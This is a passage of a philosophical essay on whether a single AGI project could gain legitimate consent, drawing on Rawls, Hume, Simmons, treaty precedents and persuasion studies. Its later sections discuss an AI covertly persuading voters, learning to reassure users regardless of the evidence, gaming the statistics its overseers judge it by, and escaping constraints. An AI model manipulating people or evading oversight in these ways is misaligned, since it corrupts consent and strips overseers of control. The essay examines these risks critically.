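Rawls also rejected a world state. Following Kant, he thought that a world government would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire whose regions constantly fought for their freedom. A project that could disarm every army might avoid the civil wars, but only by making the despotism more secure. Rawls did expect peoples to set up organisations to regulate their cooperation, so his representatives might approve a treaty that limited large training runs. But they would have strong reasons to refuse an organisation that could overrule their own governments on any matter.

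Representatives of peoples might object even to a project that ruled well. Suppose the single project governed everyone kindly and permanently in a third of its good futures, or 25 of the 75 percentage points. An individual might value such a world at 100, but a people's representative might value it at only 60, because her society would have lost control of its own affairs. For her, the single project's score would drop from 75 + 0.20*t* to 65 + 0.20*t*, and the project could beat the rivals only if life under the tyranny were better than the good future.

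Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, two philosophers who otherwise admired Rawls's theory, thought he was wrong to put peoples behind the veil. They proposed a global original position that included every person in the world. Their case, put briefly, is this:

1. The veil should hide facts that people did nothing to deserve, such as their race or their parents' wealth.
2. Nobody deserves to be born in Norway instead of Niger, yet this can affect a person's life at least as much as her class does.
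3. Trade, finance and international rules already shape people's prospects across borders, as a country's institutions do within them.
4. So the choosers should include everyone, and the veil should hide their nationality.

Beitz and Pogge concluded that people behind the veil would want the world economy to benefit the poorest people in the world, not only the poorest in each country. Rawls and his defenders answer that duties of this kind depend on shared political and economic institutions, and that the world as a whole has too few of them. A successful AGI project would weaken that answer. If one organisation automated most of the world's economy and decided who could use its systems, people everywhere would depend on the same institution far more than they do now.

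A chooser who didn't know her nationality would very probably come from outside Forethought's nine founding countries, so she would want a very good explanation of why the US should hold most of the equity. But she would be more open to a single project than someone representing a whole people, because she would value national independence mainly for what it did for individuals.

A global original position doesn't necessarily lead to a global ruler. Pogge himself wanted to divide political authority among units of many sizes, from neighbourhoods to the whole world, without letting any of them dominate. Beitz and Pogge wanted everyone's interests to count equally, and several institutions that checked one another might serve that aim better than one.

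Later generations complicate the choice further. Anyone who knows she will be born in the next century knows that humanity survives until then. If all the extinctions in the invented example happened before her birth, she could ignore them and consider only the futures in which people survive. With the single project, tyranny accounts for 20 of the remaining 95 percentage points, so her chance of living under it would be about 21%. With rivals, it would be 5 out of 85, or about 6%. She should choose the rivals unless she thinks the tyranny would be at least as good as the good future.

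The result changes if the choosers include people who might never be born. A merely possible person would have to treat extinction as the loss of her own life. If she valued never existing at 0, the calculation would be the same as before, and she would choose the single project whenever *t* was above 33. But it is strange to consult someone who may never exist, and hard to say whether she would lose anything by not being born.

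Porter and Gibbons avoid the difficulty by denying that the parties represent possible people. They argue that justice requires cooperation between generations, so each generation has a duty to preserve a just society for the next, whoever its members turn out to be. This gives the parties a reason to care about extinction without having to imagine what unborn people would want. But the choice depends on how much extra risk of tyranny the parties should accept in exchange for a smaller risk of extinction, which this duty doesn't determine.

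### Veil experiments with people and AI systems

In an influential experiment, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups of five students to agree on a rule for distributing income before they learned which income class they would belong to. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 of the 34 groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Only one group chose to make the lowest income as high as possible, as maximin recommends, and only one chose to maximise the average without a minimum, as Harsanyi would have advised. Two groups chose to limit the gap between rich and poor, and the other seven couldn't agree.

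Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, applied the idea to AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). They ran five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for small cash bonuses, though the other three members were really computer programs. The group's fields ranged from bare to densely wooded, and an AI assistant could help with the harvest. The participant chose whether the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, by working in the richest fields, or help the worst-off players. Some participants knew which field they would have, and others chose before they found out.

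In the initial study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, but the analysis included only 209 people, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6. Two larger studies found odds 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. The effect also appeared when participants knew they were playing with computer programs. It was not statistically significant when the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", which suggests that people needed to see the choice in moral terms.

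Weidinger and her colleagues then asked whether people would stand by their decision. In one of the larger studies, some participants who had chosen the rule that helped the worst-off were moved to a rich field, where the other rule would have benefited them more. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their rule, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start.

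Participants' reasons fit Rawls's conclusions better than his account of how the parties would reach them. His parties are self-interested and choose cautiously because they might end up worst off. But in the initial study, people's attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in their choices behind the veil, and whether they mentioned fairness explained 51%. Weidinger and colleagues take this as evidence that the veil encourages people to think about fairness. Their results support that reading, but don't show that maximin is the rational way to deal with an unknown future.

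These studies could help a developer decide what an AI assistant should do when it can't help everyone, but they don't test whether the developer has a right to rule. Participants could choose whom the assistant would help but not who should control it, and they couldn't decide to do without it. Their bonuses were at most a few pounds, and no choice could lead to extinction or permanent tyranny. One person chose the rule for the whole group without asking the other members, so the design presupposed the kind of power that a single project would have to justify.

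The findings may not apply everywhere, either. The participants lived in the United Kingdom. The researchers said in a PsyPost interview, *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that it would be good to see whether the results held across a wide range of regions and cultures. They also offered participants only two rules, so nobody could choose the combination of a high average and a guaranteed minimum that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred.

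Deck and colleagues repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Of 33 groups of agents, 29 chose the rule that combined a high average income with a guaranteed minimum. This looks close to the human result, but it depended on which models the researchers used and the language in which they described the agents. With American models, 21 of 33 groups chose that rule and four chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible. With Chinese models, the figures were 15 and 14.

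To use simulations like these to show what humanity would choose, a project would first have to decide which models to use and which language to address them in. When Deck and colleagues described the agents in English, 30 of 34 groups agreed on the high average with a minimum. In Spanish, only 17 did, and 15 groups reached no agreement.

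## Consent that comes later, is shaped by the project, or cannot be withdrawn

A project that nobody has authorised might still gain approval later, once people have seen what it does with its power. Forethought recommends a plan close to this, in which the first AGI project runs under an explicitly temporary arrangement. It argues that designing a world government for the time after AGI is very hard, and that people would do it better later "with the help of AGI and ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

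The plan is attractive because voters a few years after AGI would have seen some of what superintelligence does, while voters today can only guess. But by then the project might have a decisive advantage over everyone else, and its AI might be advising most of the voters.

### Approval after the fact

In the spring of 1861, as the American Civil War began and Congress was in recess, President Abraham Lincoln enlarged the US army and navy without legal authority. He also let his generals suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge review his detention. In August Congress declared the military orders as valid as if it had authorised them in advance, but it left out habeas corpus. It did not give Lincoln the power to suspend that right until March 1863, and it limited the power to the duration of the rebellion.

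Congress excused past acts in 1861 and granted a power for the future in 1863. An AGI project that acted first would need both kinds of approval, and people could easily mistake one for the other. Suppose it shut down a rival laboratory in 2029, and voters worldwide decided in 2031 that it had been right. The laboratory's owners could give up their claim to compensation, but voters elsewhere could not give it up for them. The vote also would not entitle the project to shut down another laboratory in 2032, because it approved only the earlier shutdown.

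Rost expects this confusion to benefit a very capable ruler. If an AI authority exceeds its mandate in a crisis and handles the crisis well, people are likely to approve afterwards, and its powers grow.

People can validly consent to a project's future rule even after it has taken power. A squatter who has lived in a house for a year can sign a valid lease with the owner, provided she could have had him evicted. If he controls the police, her signature carries little weight. Similarly, the validity of a vote on the project after five years of monopoly depends on whether voters could realistically refuse. By then rival laboratories would have closed, and hospitals and power grids might depend on the project's systems. Voters might sensibly prefer the project to the chaos of switching it off, even if they would never have chosen it at the start.

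People might also get used to the project's authority. Hume observed that a nation which first obeys a usurper out of fear comes, over time, to regard his family as its lawful rulers. In Hume's account, people consent because they think long possession has already given the family a title that doesn't depend on their consent. Such consent can't be the source of the family's right, since it depends on believing that the family already has it.

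### Williams's critical theory principle

The philosopher Bernard Williams turned a similar thought into a general rule. Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, argues that a state owes a justification to everyone over whom it claims authority. He then adds what he calls the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power in question produced that acceptance. The reasoning is short:

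1. Might does not make right, so power cannot justify itself.
2. If a ruler's power is what makes people accept its justification, counting their acceptance would let the power justify itself.
3. Therefore that acceptance does not count.

Williams admits that the hard part is deciding what coercive power has "produced". Most governments run schools that present their country's institutions favourably. A woman who learned at a state school that democracy is good may later read its critics, live abroad and still believe it for reasons she can explain. In an earlier book, Williams thought that if a person discovers that somebody's power is the *sole* reason she accepts a claim, she has no reason to go on accepting it.

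In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Aytac (2022) objects that the principle rules out too much. Some people accept a state's justification because its power over others is part of their identity. A Texan might approve of an AGI project because she is proud that her country dominates it. The project's power has produced her approval, but nobody has coerced or indoctrinated her, so Aytac would not call her dominated. This is a fair objection to Williams's theory of the state, but it matters less for consent. Even if the Texan's approval is genuine, it gives the project no right over a Kenyan who has not consented.

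An AGI project could influence people's opinions through its AI's answers to questions about their health, the news and how to vote, so it would seldom need to drill anyone into agreement. A company whose chatbot praises it is not usually coercing its customers, who can compare the answer with a competitor's. But a single project's AI would have no equal, because the project had forcibly stopped everyone else from building one. The project's influence over people's opinions would therefore rest partly on the power it was asking them to accept.

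### How persuasive AI is

The largest study of political persuasion by AI, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average with a model that the researchers had told to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

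Across the conditions tested, the average shift was 9.4 points. With the most effective combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, one of the models tested, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than a point. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, but 30% of those claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-up, compared with 16% on average.

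Some of the same researchers found that AI out-persuaded elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. If 60% of voters opposed an AGI project and its AI converted 48% of them, support would rise from 40% to almost 69%, assuming that no supporters changed their minds.

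Much of that majority might not last. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a project that chose the date of the vote could hold it before the effect faded.

Votes also matter more to a project than opinions. In the larger of two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. An AI might therefore swing a referendum by getting supporters to vote, without changing any opponent's mind.

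All these participants were in paid studies and had conversations that were arranged for them. The best evidence about ordinary use suggests a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 registered American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this group's attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the corresponding shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

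Four in ten users of the persuasive chatbot never encountered the argument. Users of this version were somewhat more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company that manipulated its users would risk losing them, and that outside auditors could detect the change in the chatbot's answers.

This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot could manufacture consent by dropping hints. But the safeguards are weaker against a monopoly, because its users have no rival of similar quality to switch to and its auditors need its permission. A project that wanted a yes vote would also have little need for stealth, because in the month before a world referendum people would raise the subject themselves, and the project could openly invite them to discuss it.

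### When persuasion spoils consent

Effective persuasion doesn't by itself invalidate consent. A surgeon may be a persuasive speaker with a financial interest in operating, but if he tells a patient the truth about her tumour and she agrees because of what she has learned, her consent is valid. She can examine his argument, take it to another doctor and reject it. If he invents the tumour, her consent is invalid even if she gives it sincerely. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) explains that deception differs from argument because it always circumvents a person's rational decision-making.

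The experiments make this line harder to draw, because AI persuades mainly by offering what look like reasons. In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims per AI conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. At about one claim every 23 seconds, nobody could check them all. Participants could barely tell when their partner made inaccurate claims, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Someone who changes her mind in such a conversation is trying to respond to reasons but can't tell whether she has been given any.

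A project could mislead people in this way without planning to. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that theories which define manipulation as deliberate trickery fit AI badly, since a system may manipulate people without anyone intending it. If a project trained its AI to give answers that users liked, and users liked to hear that the project was safe, the AI might learn to reassure them regardless of the evidence. Good intentions wouldn't make the resulting consent valid, just as a patient hasn't agreed to the risk she is running if her surgeon honestly misread the scan.

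A reasonable test is whether people would still agree after hearing the best case against the project from advisers the project didn't control, and having time to check the facts. The project could let its opponents campaign with its best models and let outsiders inspect its AI's instructions. It could also hold two votes ten months apart and require a majority in both. If people agreed under those conditions, critics could not dismiss the result just because an AI had argued for it. Such a vote would be far easier to arrange while rival developers still existed.

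### Selling oneself into slavery

Suppose everyone on Earth agreed in a fair vote to be ruled by the project forever. Locke and John Stuart Mill both denied that people could validly make a similar agreement, to sell themselves into slavery.

Locke's reason, in section 23 of the *Second Treatise*, is again that nobody can transfer a power over his own life that he doesn't have. He contrasts slavery with a kind of service described in Exodus. People sold themselves into that service, but the master had to release them after a fixed time, or immediately if he knocked out an eye or a tooth.

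In section 121, Locke holds that a person who expressly joins a commonwealth remains its subject for life, unless the government is dissolved or releases him. This is tolerable because the people as a whole keep the power to remove a legislature that betrays their trust. Even if they formally kept that power under an AGI project, they couldn't use it against one that could disarm every army.

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that respect for liberty is no reason to uphold a man's sale of himself into slavery. We normally let people do as they choose with their own lives because we respect their liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up all later use of it. Mill writes that it is "not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom". His argument doesn't depend on God's ownership of human life.

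People make other irreversible choices that we treat as valid. A woman who gives her brother a kidney can't have it back. But she hasn't given him a right to her other organs or to her obedience, and she still makes every later decision about her body. A permanent ruler, by contrast, would take over decisions that people hadn't yet thought about.

A better defence of the project is that people sometimes have good reason to restrict their own future choices. Ulysses ordered his sailors to bind him to the mast and ignore any pleas for release, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. Countries might likewise want a ban on dangerous AI research that none of them could leave in a moment of temptation. This reasoning supports a ban that is hard to leave, but it gives much less support to a ruler that nobody can remove, because Ulysses' crew untied him once they had passed the Sirens.

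### Three months' notice

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain the events. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Governments still dispute whether it followed the procedure properly, but in practice leaving restored its freedom to build the nuclear weapons it had promised to forgo.

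Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a party to such a treaty may by default leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give twelve months' notice. A country that thought it could leave the project might find that it had no legal right to.

Adding a three-month withdrawal clause would be easy, but its value would depend on when a country used it. If New Zealand left in the first year, it could probably rejoin a field of competing developers. If it left after the project had superintelligence, it would regain the right to train its own models but would have no frontier chips and no hope of catching up. Training a large model would also put it in bad standing. Above all, a project with a decisive advantage could go on ruling its former members, including New Zealand. North Korea's neighbours had no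 such power over it after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A right to leave therefore protects a country's consent only while leaving makes a difference. After that, people could withdraw their consent only if they could end the project.

### Who could end an interim arrangement

Forethought's remedy is a time limit. Its draft treaty sets up an interim arrangement and requires a definitive one within five years after AGI is developed or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The limit is sensible in principle, but the draft doesn't specify what happens if governments miss it. An expert committee may decide when AGI has arrived, and the draft doesn't specify who appoints its members. If the project appointed them, it could delay the start of the five years.

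The model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) sets out the temporary terms that took effect on 20 August 1964. They gave the American company Comsat 61% of the votes at first and guaranteed that its share would never fall below half. Governments met in Washington in February and March 1969 to negotiate a permanent agreement, as the conference's *List of Documents* (1969) records. The permanent agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), opened for signature in 1971 and came into force in 1973. It barred any member from casting more than 40% of the votes.

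This is encouraging because a dominant founder did give up its majority, though it did so late. The founders had aimed to have permanent terms in force by January 1970, but they missed the date and the temporary terms continued for three more years. The other members also had a strong bargaining position. A satellite telephone call needs a ground station at each end, so the US could not run a global network without their cooperation. A project that had automated its own research and most of the economy might not need its partners.

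The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less encouraging precedent. It had an initial term of 25 years, after which its parties would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent, along with the privileges of the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

The kill switches and divided model weights in Forethought's wider proposal could help to enforce the time limit better than a written expiry date alone, since nobody could decrypt the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. But a kill switch would be frightening to use once hospitals and food supplies depended on the data centres. And if the founders unlocked a model in 2030 and somebody copied it, they could not be sure of locking it again in 2035.

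Expiry would be more credible if the project's powers lapsed unless someone renewed them. The British Parliament, for example, has to renew the legislation behind military discipline at least every five years. That works partly because soldiers would know if their orders had lost their legal basis, and many might refuse to follow them. The project's founders could similarly design the AI to stop accepting the board's orders on a set date unless the members' parliaments had voted to continue. This would work only if the board couldn't rewrite the rule and engineers could make it hold against a superintelligence. Rost notes that nobody has yet demonstrated constraints that would hold regardless of the AI's abilities.

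Rost also explains why the Roman dictator's six-month limit once worked. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC to deal with a military crisis, resigned after sixteen days. He was only somewhat more powerful than the people around him, he lived among them, and they could have punished him for staying on. If the founders want the same pressure on the project's board, they would have to renegotiate before the project gains a decisive advantage, which may happen much less than five years after AGI.

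### Agreeing to what nobody can follow

A renewal vote would also require people to judge how the project had done. Rost distinguishes two ways they might fail to understand a powerful AI. Its reasoning may be opaque, meaning that people lack the tools or the permission to see it. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a secret commercial formula when sentencing criminals, with warnings about its limits. The developer could have solved that problem by publishing the formula. The reasoning may instead be incomprehensible, meaning that people couldn't follow it even with full access and better tools.

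Patients consent to general anaesthetics that even specialists don't fully understand, relying on other doctors, published death rates and a regulator that can withdraw the drug. Rost argues that such substitutes for understanding fail together when the gap in ability between overseers and what they oversee is large enough. A legislature can keep a central bank in check, even when the bank explains itself badly, by looking at inflation and replacing the governor. Overseers of a superintelligence might be unable to follow its explanations, tell whether it had caused the results, or enforce a penalty. It could also foresee which statistics they would use to judge it and improve those at the expense of everything else.

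A human board in charge of an AI would be easier to question than an AI that ruled by itself, but its members might understand the AI's plans no better than the voters did. The board would then be asking people to approve decisions that it had itself accepted on trust.

The argument is strongest against open-ended power. If a project promised to halve deaths from malaria in ten years, independent doctors could count the deaths, and people could give informed agreement to that task without understanding the methods. They could not give informed agreement to a mandate to steer civilisation well, because there is no comparable way to measure success. Rost similarly suggests that such an AI should work only where people can judge it by results, and that several AI systems should check one another. A single project could run several systems, but the same board would be in charge of them all.

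### People not yet born

If people approved a project in 2026 and voted on it again in 2045, about 2.5 billion of those alive would not have been born in time for the first vote. Locke thought a father could not bind his children by any agreement. Hume used the same point against the idea of an original contract, which assumes that fathers can bind even their most distant descendants. He says republican writers never allow this.

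Hume then asks what would happen if one human generation died all at once and another took its place, as happens with silkworms and butterflies. The new generation could choose its own government by general consent, without regard to its ancestors' laws. But people die and are born every hour, so a whole new generation never arrives together to make that choice. Hume concludes that, for the sake of stability, the young should largely conform to the constitution they find.

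Thomas Jefferson drew the opposite conclusion in a September 1789 letter to James Madison. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and argued that every constitution and law "naturally expires" after that time. Madison replied that laws which lapsed on schedule would invite disorder, and that the living owe something for the improvements the dead have left them.

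Hume and Madison have the better case for ordinary governments, because a new generation can change the constitution gradually without starting again. Young Britons never agreed to the laws they grew up under, but they can vote to repeal them. A project that nobody could remove would take away this ability to change the rules, and the argument for conforming would be much weaker.

Forethought plays down the value of asking everyone now because most beings with moral status will live in the future, and neither a coalition of democracies nor a global democracy would represent them. That is true, but it hardly favours the coalition over the global democracy. Nobody can ask future people what they want, so the best way to respect their choices is to leave them choices to make, and a permanent project would leave them very few.

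The project might even influence who those future people were. Forethought wants each country's voting power fixed in advance, partly because a government could otherwise gain votes by quickly creating digital citizens. A project that asked for renewed consent in 2045 could similarly design new minds that were certain to approve of it. Under Williams's principle, their approval would not count even if it were sincere.

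## The objection that no government has had such consent

Consent theory sets a standard that no country meets. Nobody ever asked today's French citizens whether they accepted the French state, yet most people think they should pay its taxes and obey its courts. A defender of a single AGI project could complain that its critics are applying a test to the project that they would never apply to France. The complaint runs:

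1. Existing states did not begin with their people's consent, and few of their citizens have consented since.
2. Some of these states have authority all the same.
3. So a ruler can have authority without consent.
4. So a lack of consent does not disqualify an AGI project.

### How governments began

Good evidence supports the opening premise. Hume observed that almost every government on record began in conquest, usurpation or both. A bold man with an army can master a people a hundred times more numerous than his followers, partly because he keeps his enemies from meeting and learning how many they are. Hume thought little better of elections held without an established government, which he said were decided by a few great men or by a crowd following a ringleader.

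Hume was equally sceptical about the Revolution of 1688, the event that British believers in consent admired most, in which William and Mary replaced James II on the throne. He pointed out that it changed only the royal part of the government, and that "the majority of seven hundred" decided the change for nearly ten million people. If he meant just over half of 700 members of Parliament, about one person in 28,000 made the decision. He didn't doubt that most of the ten million were content with the result, but they had no choice in it, and the new government punished people who refused to submit. He also reckoned that in ancient Athens, counting women, slaves and foreigners, fewer than a tenth of the people who had to obey the laws ever voted for them.

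An AGI project could easily have a better start than the Norman Conquest. William the Conqueror did not ask the English for their consent, whereas nine elected parliaments that govern about 770 million people could ratify Forethought's draft treaty. If people owe obedience to a state that grew out of the Conquest, it seems arbitrary to say that they could never owe it to the project.

Hume called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government, but said that it had very seldom existed, so governments must also have some other foundation. He based the duty to obey on necessity, because society could not survive otherwise. He thought people should keep promises for much the same reason, so he saw no point in deriving the duty to obey from a promise.

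At most, the objection shows that a government such as France's can have authority without consent. An AGI project would still have to show what gives it authority. A critic of the project can therefore either deny that France has authority, or accept that it does and ask whether the project has whatever gives France its authority.

### Simmons's philosophical anarchism

Simmons (1999) concludes in *Justification and Legitimacy* that no existing state is legitimate with respect to even a majority of its subjects. He defines a state's legitimacy as an exclusive right to impose duties on its subjects, to have them comply and to enforce the duties by coercion. He argues that a state can gain this right over a person only through her own dealings with it, such as her free consent, and that hardly anyone has consented.

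According to Simmons's *Political Obligation and Authority*, this position, called philosophical anarchism, holds that people should stop presuming that they must obey the state and should instead decide case by case how to respond. Despite its name, it doesn't require anyone to overthrow the state. People will often have good reason to do what the law requires, since murder, for example, is wrong whether or not a parliament forbids it. Simmons also thinks that some illegitimate states do enough good to deserve support.

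He adds that a ruler with no right to rule may still do what anyone else is allowed to do. For example, he thinks the Nazi government was justified in punishing rapists even though it should not have existed.

On this view, an AGI project would be in the same position as France. It could justifiably stop a laboratory from releasing an engineered virus, as anyone could. If it cured diseases and treated people decently, they would have a reason to help it, or at least not to sabotage it. It would also have authority over people who had freely joined, since Simmons thinks a state can be legitimate for one person but not for her neighbour.

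The project could not claim to be the only body allowed to develop AI, and its orders could not create new duties for the researcher in Nairobi if her work endangered nobody. Simmons holds that every illegitimate state does wrong when it seizes a monopoly on force, and a project that seized one worldwide would wrong far more people in the same way. So he agrees with the project's defenders that consent theorists should treat it like a state, but this barely helps the defenders, because he thinks states have no right to rule either.

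Many people will find Simmons's conclusion hard to accept, because a Dane who cheats on a fair tax seems to break a duty to Denmark even if she never agreed to be Danish. Simmons can reply that she may be wronging other people by not doing her share, but that she owes the Danish state no obedience as such. Anyone who finds this unconvincing needs another account of where Denmark's authority comes from.

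### Whether a project could borrow a state's authority

Democratic theorists base a government's authority on equality. When people disagree but need a common decision, a fair vote gives each of them an equal say, and someone who defies the result claims more than her share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Peter Singer's remark that such people put themselves in the position of dictators, though it adds that an assembly's authority ends if it denies people basic liberties. An American government project could claim this kind of authority over Americans, because they elect the government, but not over Kenyans. If it overruled Kenya's elected parliament, Singer's complaint would apply to the project.

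Rawls appealed instead to a natural duty to support just institutions, which people have whether or not they agreed to it. According to *Authority plurality and anarchist scepticism*, he thought most people must obey the law because their societies are just or nearly so. But Rawls held that people must comply only with just institutions that already exist and apply to them. If just institutions don't exist yet, people must help create them only when this requires little sacrifice. A proposed AGI project could ask for that help if its design were just, but it could not yet ask for obedience.

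Simmons has a further objection to Rawls, which he calls the problem of particularity. If justice is the reason to support an institution, an American has as much reason to support just institutions in Sweden as at home, so the duty can't explain why she owes obedience to the United States in particular. A worldwide project would escape this problem only after it had its monopoly, because until then there would be other arrangements to support.

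The easiest test for the project to borrow is Raz's, under which authority is justified if people follow their own reasons better by obeying it. How the project began doesn't matter under this test. However, Raz limited it to matters on which getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself, which would probably exclude whether parents should let an AI raise their children. The project would also need evidence that it meets the test. Denmark can cite decades of safe drinking water and falling road deaths, but a new project would have no record.

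The philosopher Christopher Wellman offers a defence of the state that seems made for an AGI project, because it is about rescuing people from danger. In *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?*, a debate with Simmons, he relies on three claims:

- States supply vitally important benefits.
- People could not have these benefits without states.
- States supply them without imposing unreasonable costs on their subjects.

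Protection from extinction would be a vital benefit, but the claim that people could get it in no other way is much weaker for the project than the equivalent claim is for a state. Places where government has collapsed, such as Somalia in the 1990s, show what life without a state can be like. Nobody has comparable evidence about a world with several well-regulated AI developers. Under a permanent monopoly, everyone would also lose any chance of an alternative, which is a greater sacrifice than the part of her income that a taxpayer gives up.

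### What makes a project different from a state

Someone who thinks states don't need consent might still think an AGI project does, because the two differ in important ways. Some of these differences are reasons to ask for people's consent first, and others are only reasons to be careful. One way to identify the first kind is to ask which differences would still matter if the project were certain to use its power well.

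Unlike the subjects of existing governments, people can be asked for their consent before an AGI project begins. It is too late to ask the English for consent to the Norman Conquest, and dissolving England until everyone had agreed to it would do enormous harm. Hume made a similar point about land. He thought that almost every estate must at some time have passed through fraud or violence, and that society couldn't function if courts traced every title back to its origin. That is a good reason to let a family in Kent keep a house on land that a Norman baron stole, but it doesn't give anyone permission to steal a house today.

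Hume also gave present possession considerable weight in politics, "because of the disorders which attend all revolutions and changes of government". This reasoning favors existing states. A project that disarmed them would cause a revolution, so its defenders can't rely on Hume's tolerance of old governments until the project has itself become an old government.

Even a project certain to rule well would have a reason to ask for consent, just as a surgeon sure of success must still ask a patient who is awake. This difference therefore strengthens the demand for consent, though it doesn't make unanimity easier to get. Hume also warned that people's consent counts least when a new government is being set up, because force or political craft usually settles the matter. But as of December 2026 no single project exists, and governments could still put a proposal to their voters. Hume excused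 the founders of states on the ground that human affairs hardly ever allow for consent. That excuse would be much less convincing from founders who had years to ask and chose not to.

Another difference is that an AGI project might have no rival power left. Hume observed that no man could subject a multitude by his own strength, so a ruler needs other people to enforce his commands. A usurper's soldiers may want him gone, and may obey only because none of them knows that the others feel the same. James II lost his throne partly because some of his officers, including the future Duke of Marlborough, went over to William. A project with an automated army would not depend on officers who could defect.

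Forethought recommends giving several governments real control over the project, partly so that the others could resist if one of them became more authoritarian. This is sensible, but it is mainly a precaution. Denmark's authority over Danes doesn't come from the existence of Sweden, and a project that was certain to behave well would need no rival to restrain it. If people are owed a say at all, the absence of rivals makes it more important to get their agreement at the start, because they may be unable to enforce a refusal later.

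The possibility of permanent error is also a reason for caution. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, whereas a mistake by an AGI project with a decisive advantage might last as long as the project did. Asking everyone would not remove that danger, since eight billion people could all agree to a terrible choice. Permanence raises the standard any consent must meet, but it doesn't show that consent is required. It is also a reason not to wait too long, since extinction would be permanent too.

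Finally, a project would have no established practice of accountability. Denmark has courts, a free press and a long tradition of prime ministers leaving office when they lose. Forethought notes that companies' governance rules were not designed for political power or tested on it. Once the company had AGI, a chief executive might outwit the board, collude with the largest shareholders or ignore both. A government project would inherit some of its country's institutions, but none of them has had to control a superintelligence.

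A perfectly reliable project wouldn't need this kind of supervision, so the lack of supervision is again a reason for caution. It also indirectly affects the demand for consent. States that never asked for their people's consent can still appeal to fair elections or a good record. A new project could build courts and elections into its design, but until it could show that they worked, it would have less to offer in place of consent than Denmark does.

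### Soares on acting without the world's agreement

All this assumes that somebody has time to design a project and ask people about it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, argued in 2022 that there might be no such opportunity. He discusses a "pivotal act", a drastic step by a small group that stops anyone from destroying the world with AI. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, posted under the name So8res, he answers people who object that a small group should not have so much control:

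1. Ideally, a competent worldwide collaboration would manage the arrival of AGI.
2. No such collaboration exists.
3. If nobody acts, AI will probably destroy humanity.
4. So the job of preventing this "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero".
5. That group must not decide how the future goes. It should end the danger and hand the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress.

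Hume held a harsher version of this view. He thought that when a government collapses completely, every wise man hopes for a general with an obedient army to take power quickly, because the people are unfit to choose a master. Hume's general stays on as ruler, whereas Soares wants the group to avoid imposing its own moral opinions. Soares asks readers to imagine how tragic it would have been if the Romans had made their own morals permanent.

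The argument is persuasive about a true last resort, when there is no time to ask anyone. Its weak point is how a group would know it was in that position. Suppose five laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that only their own drastic action can save the world. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Each laboratory might also see the other four as the danger it has to act against.

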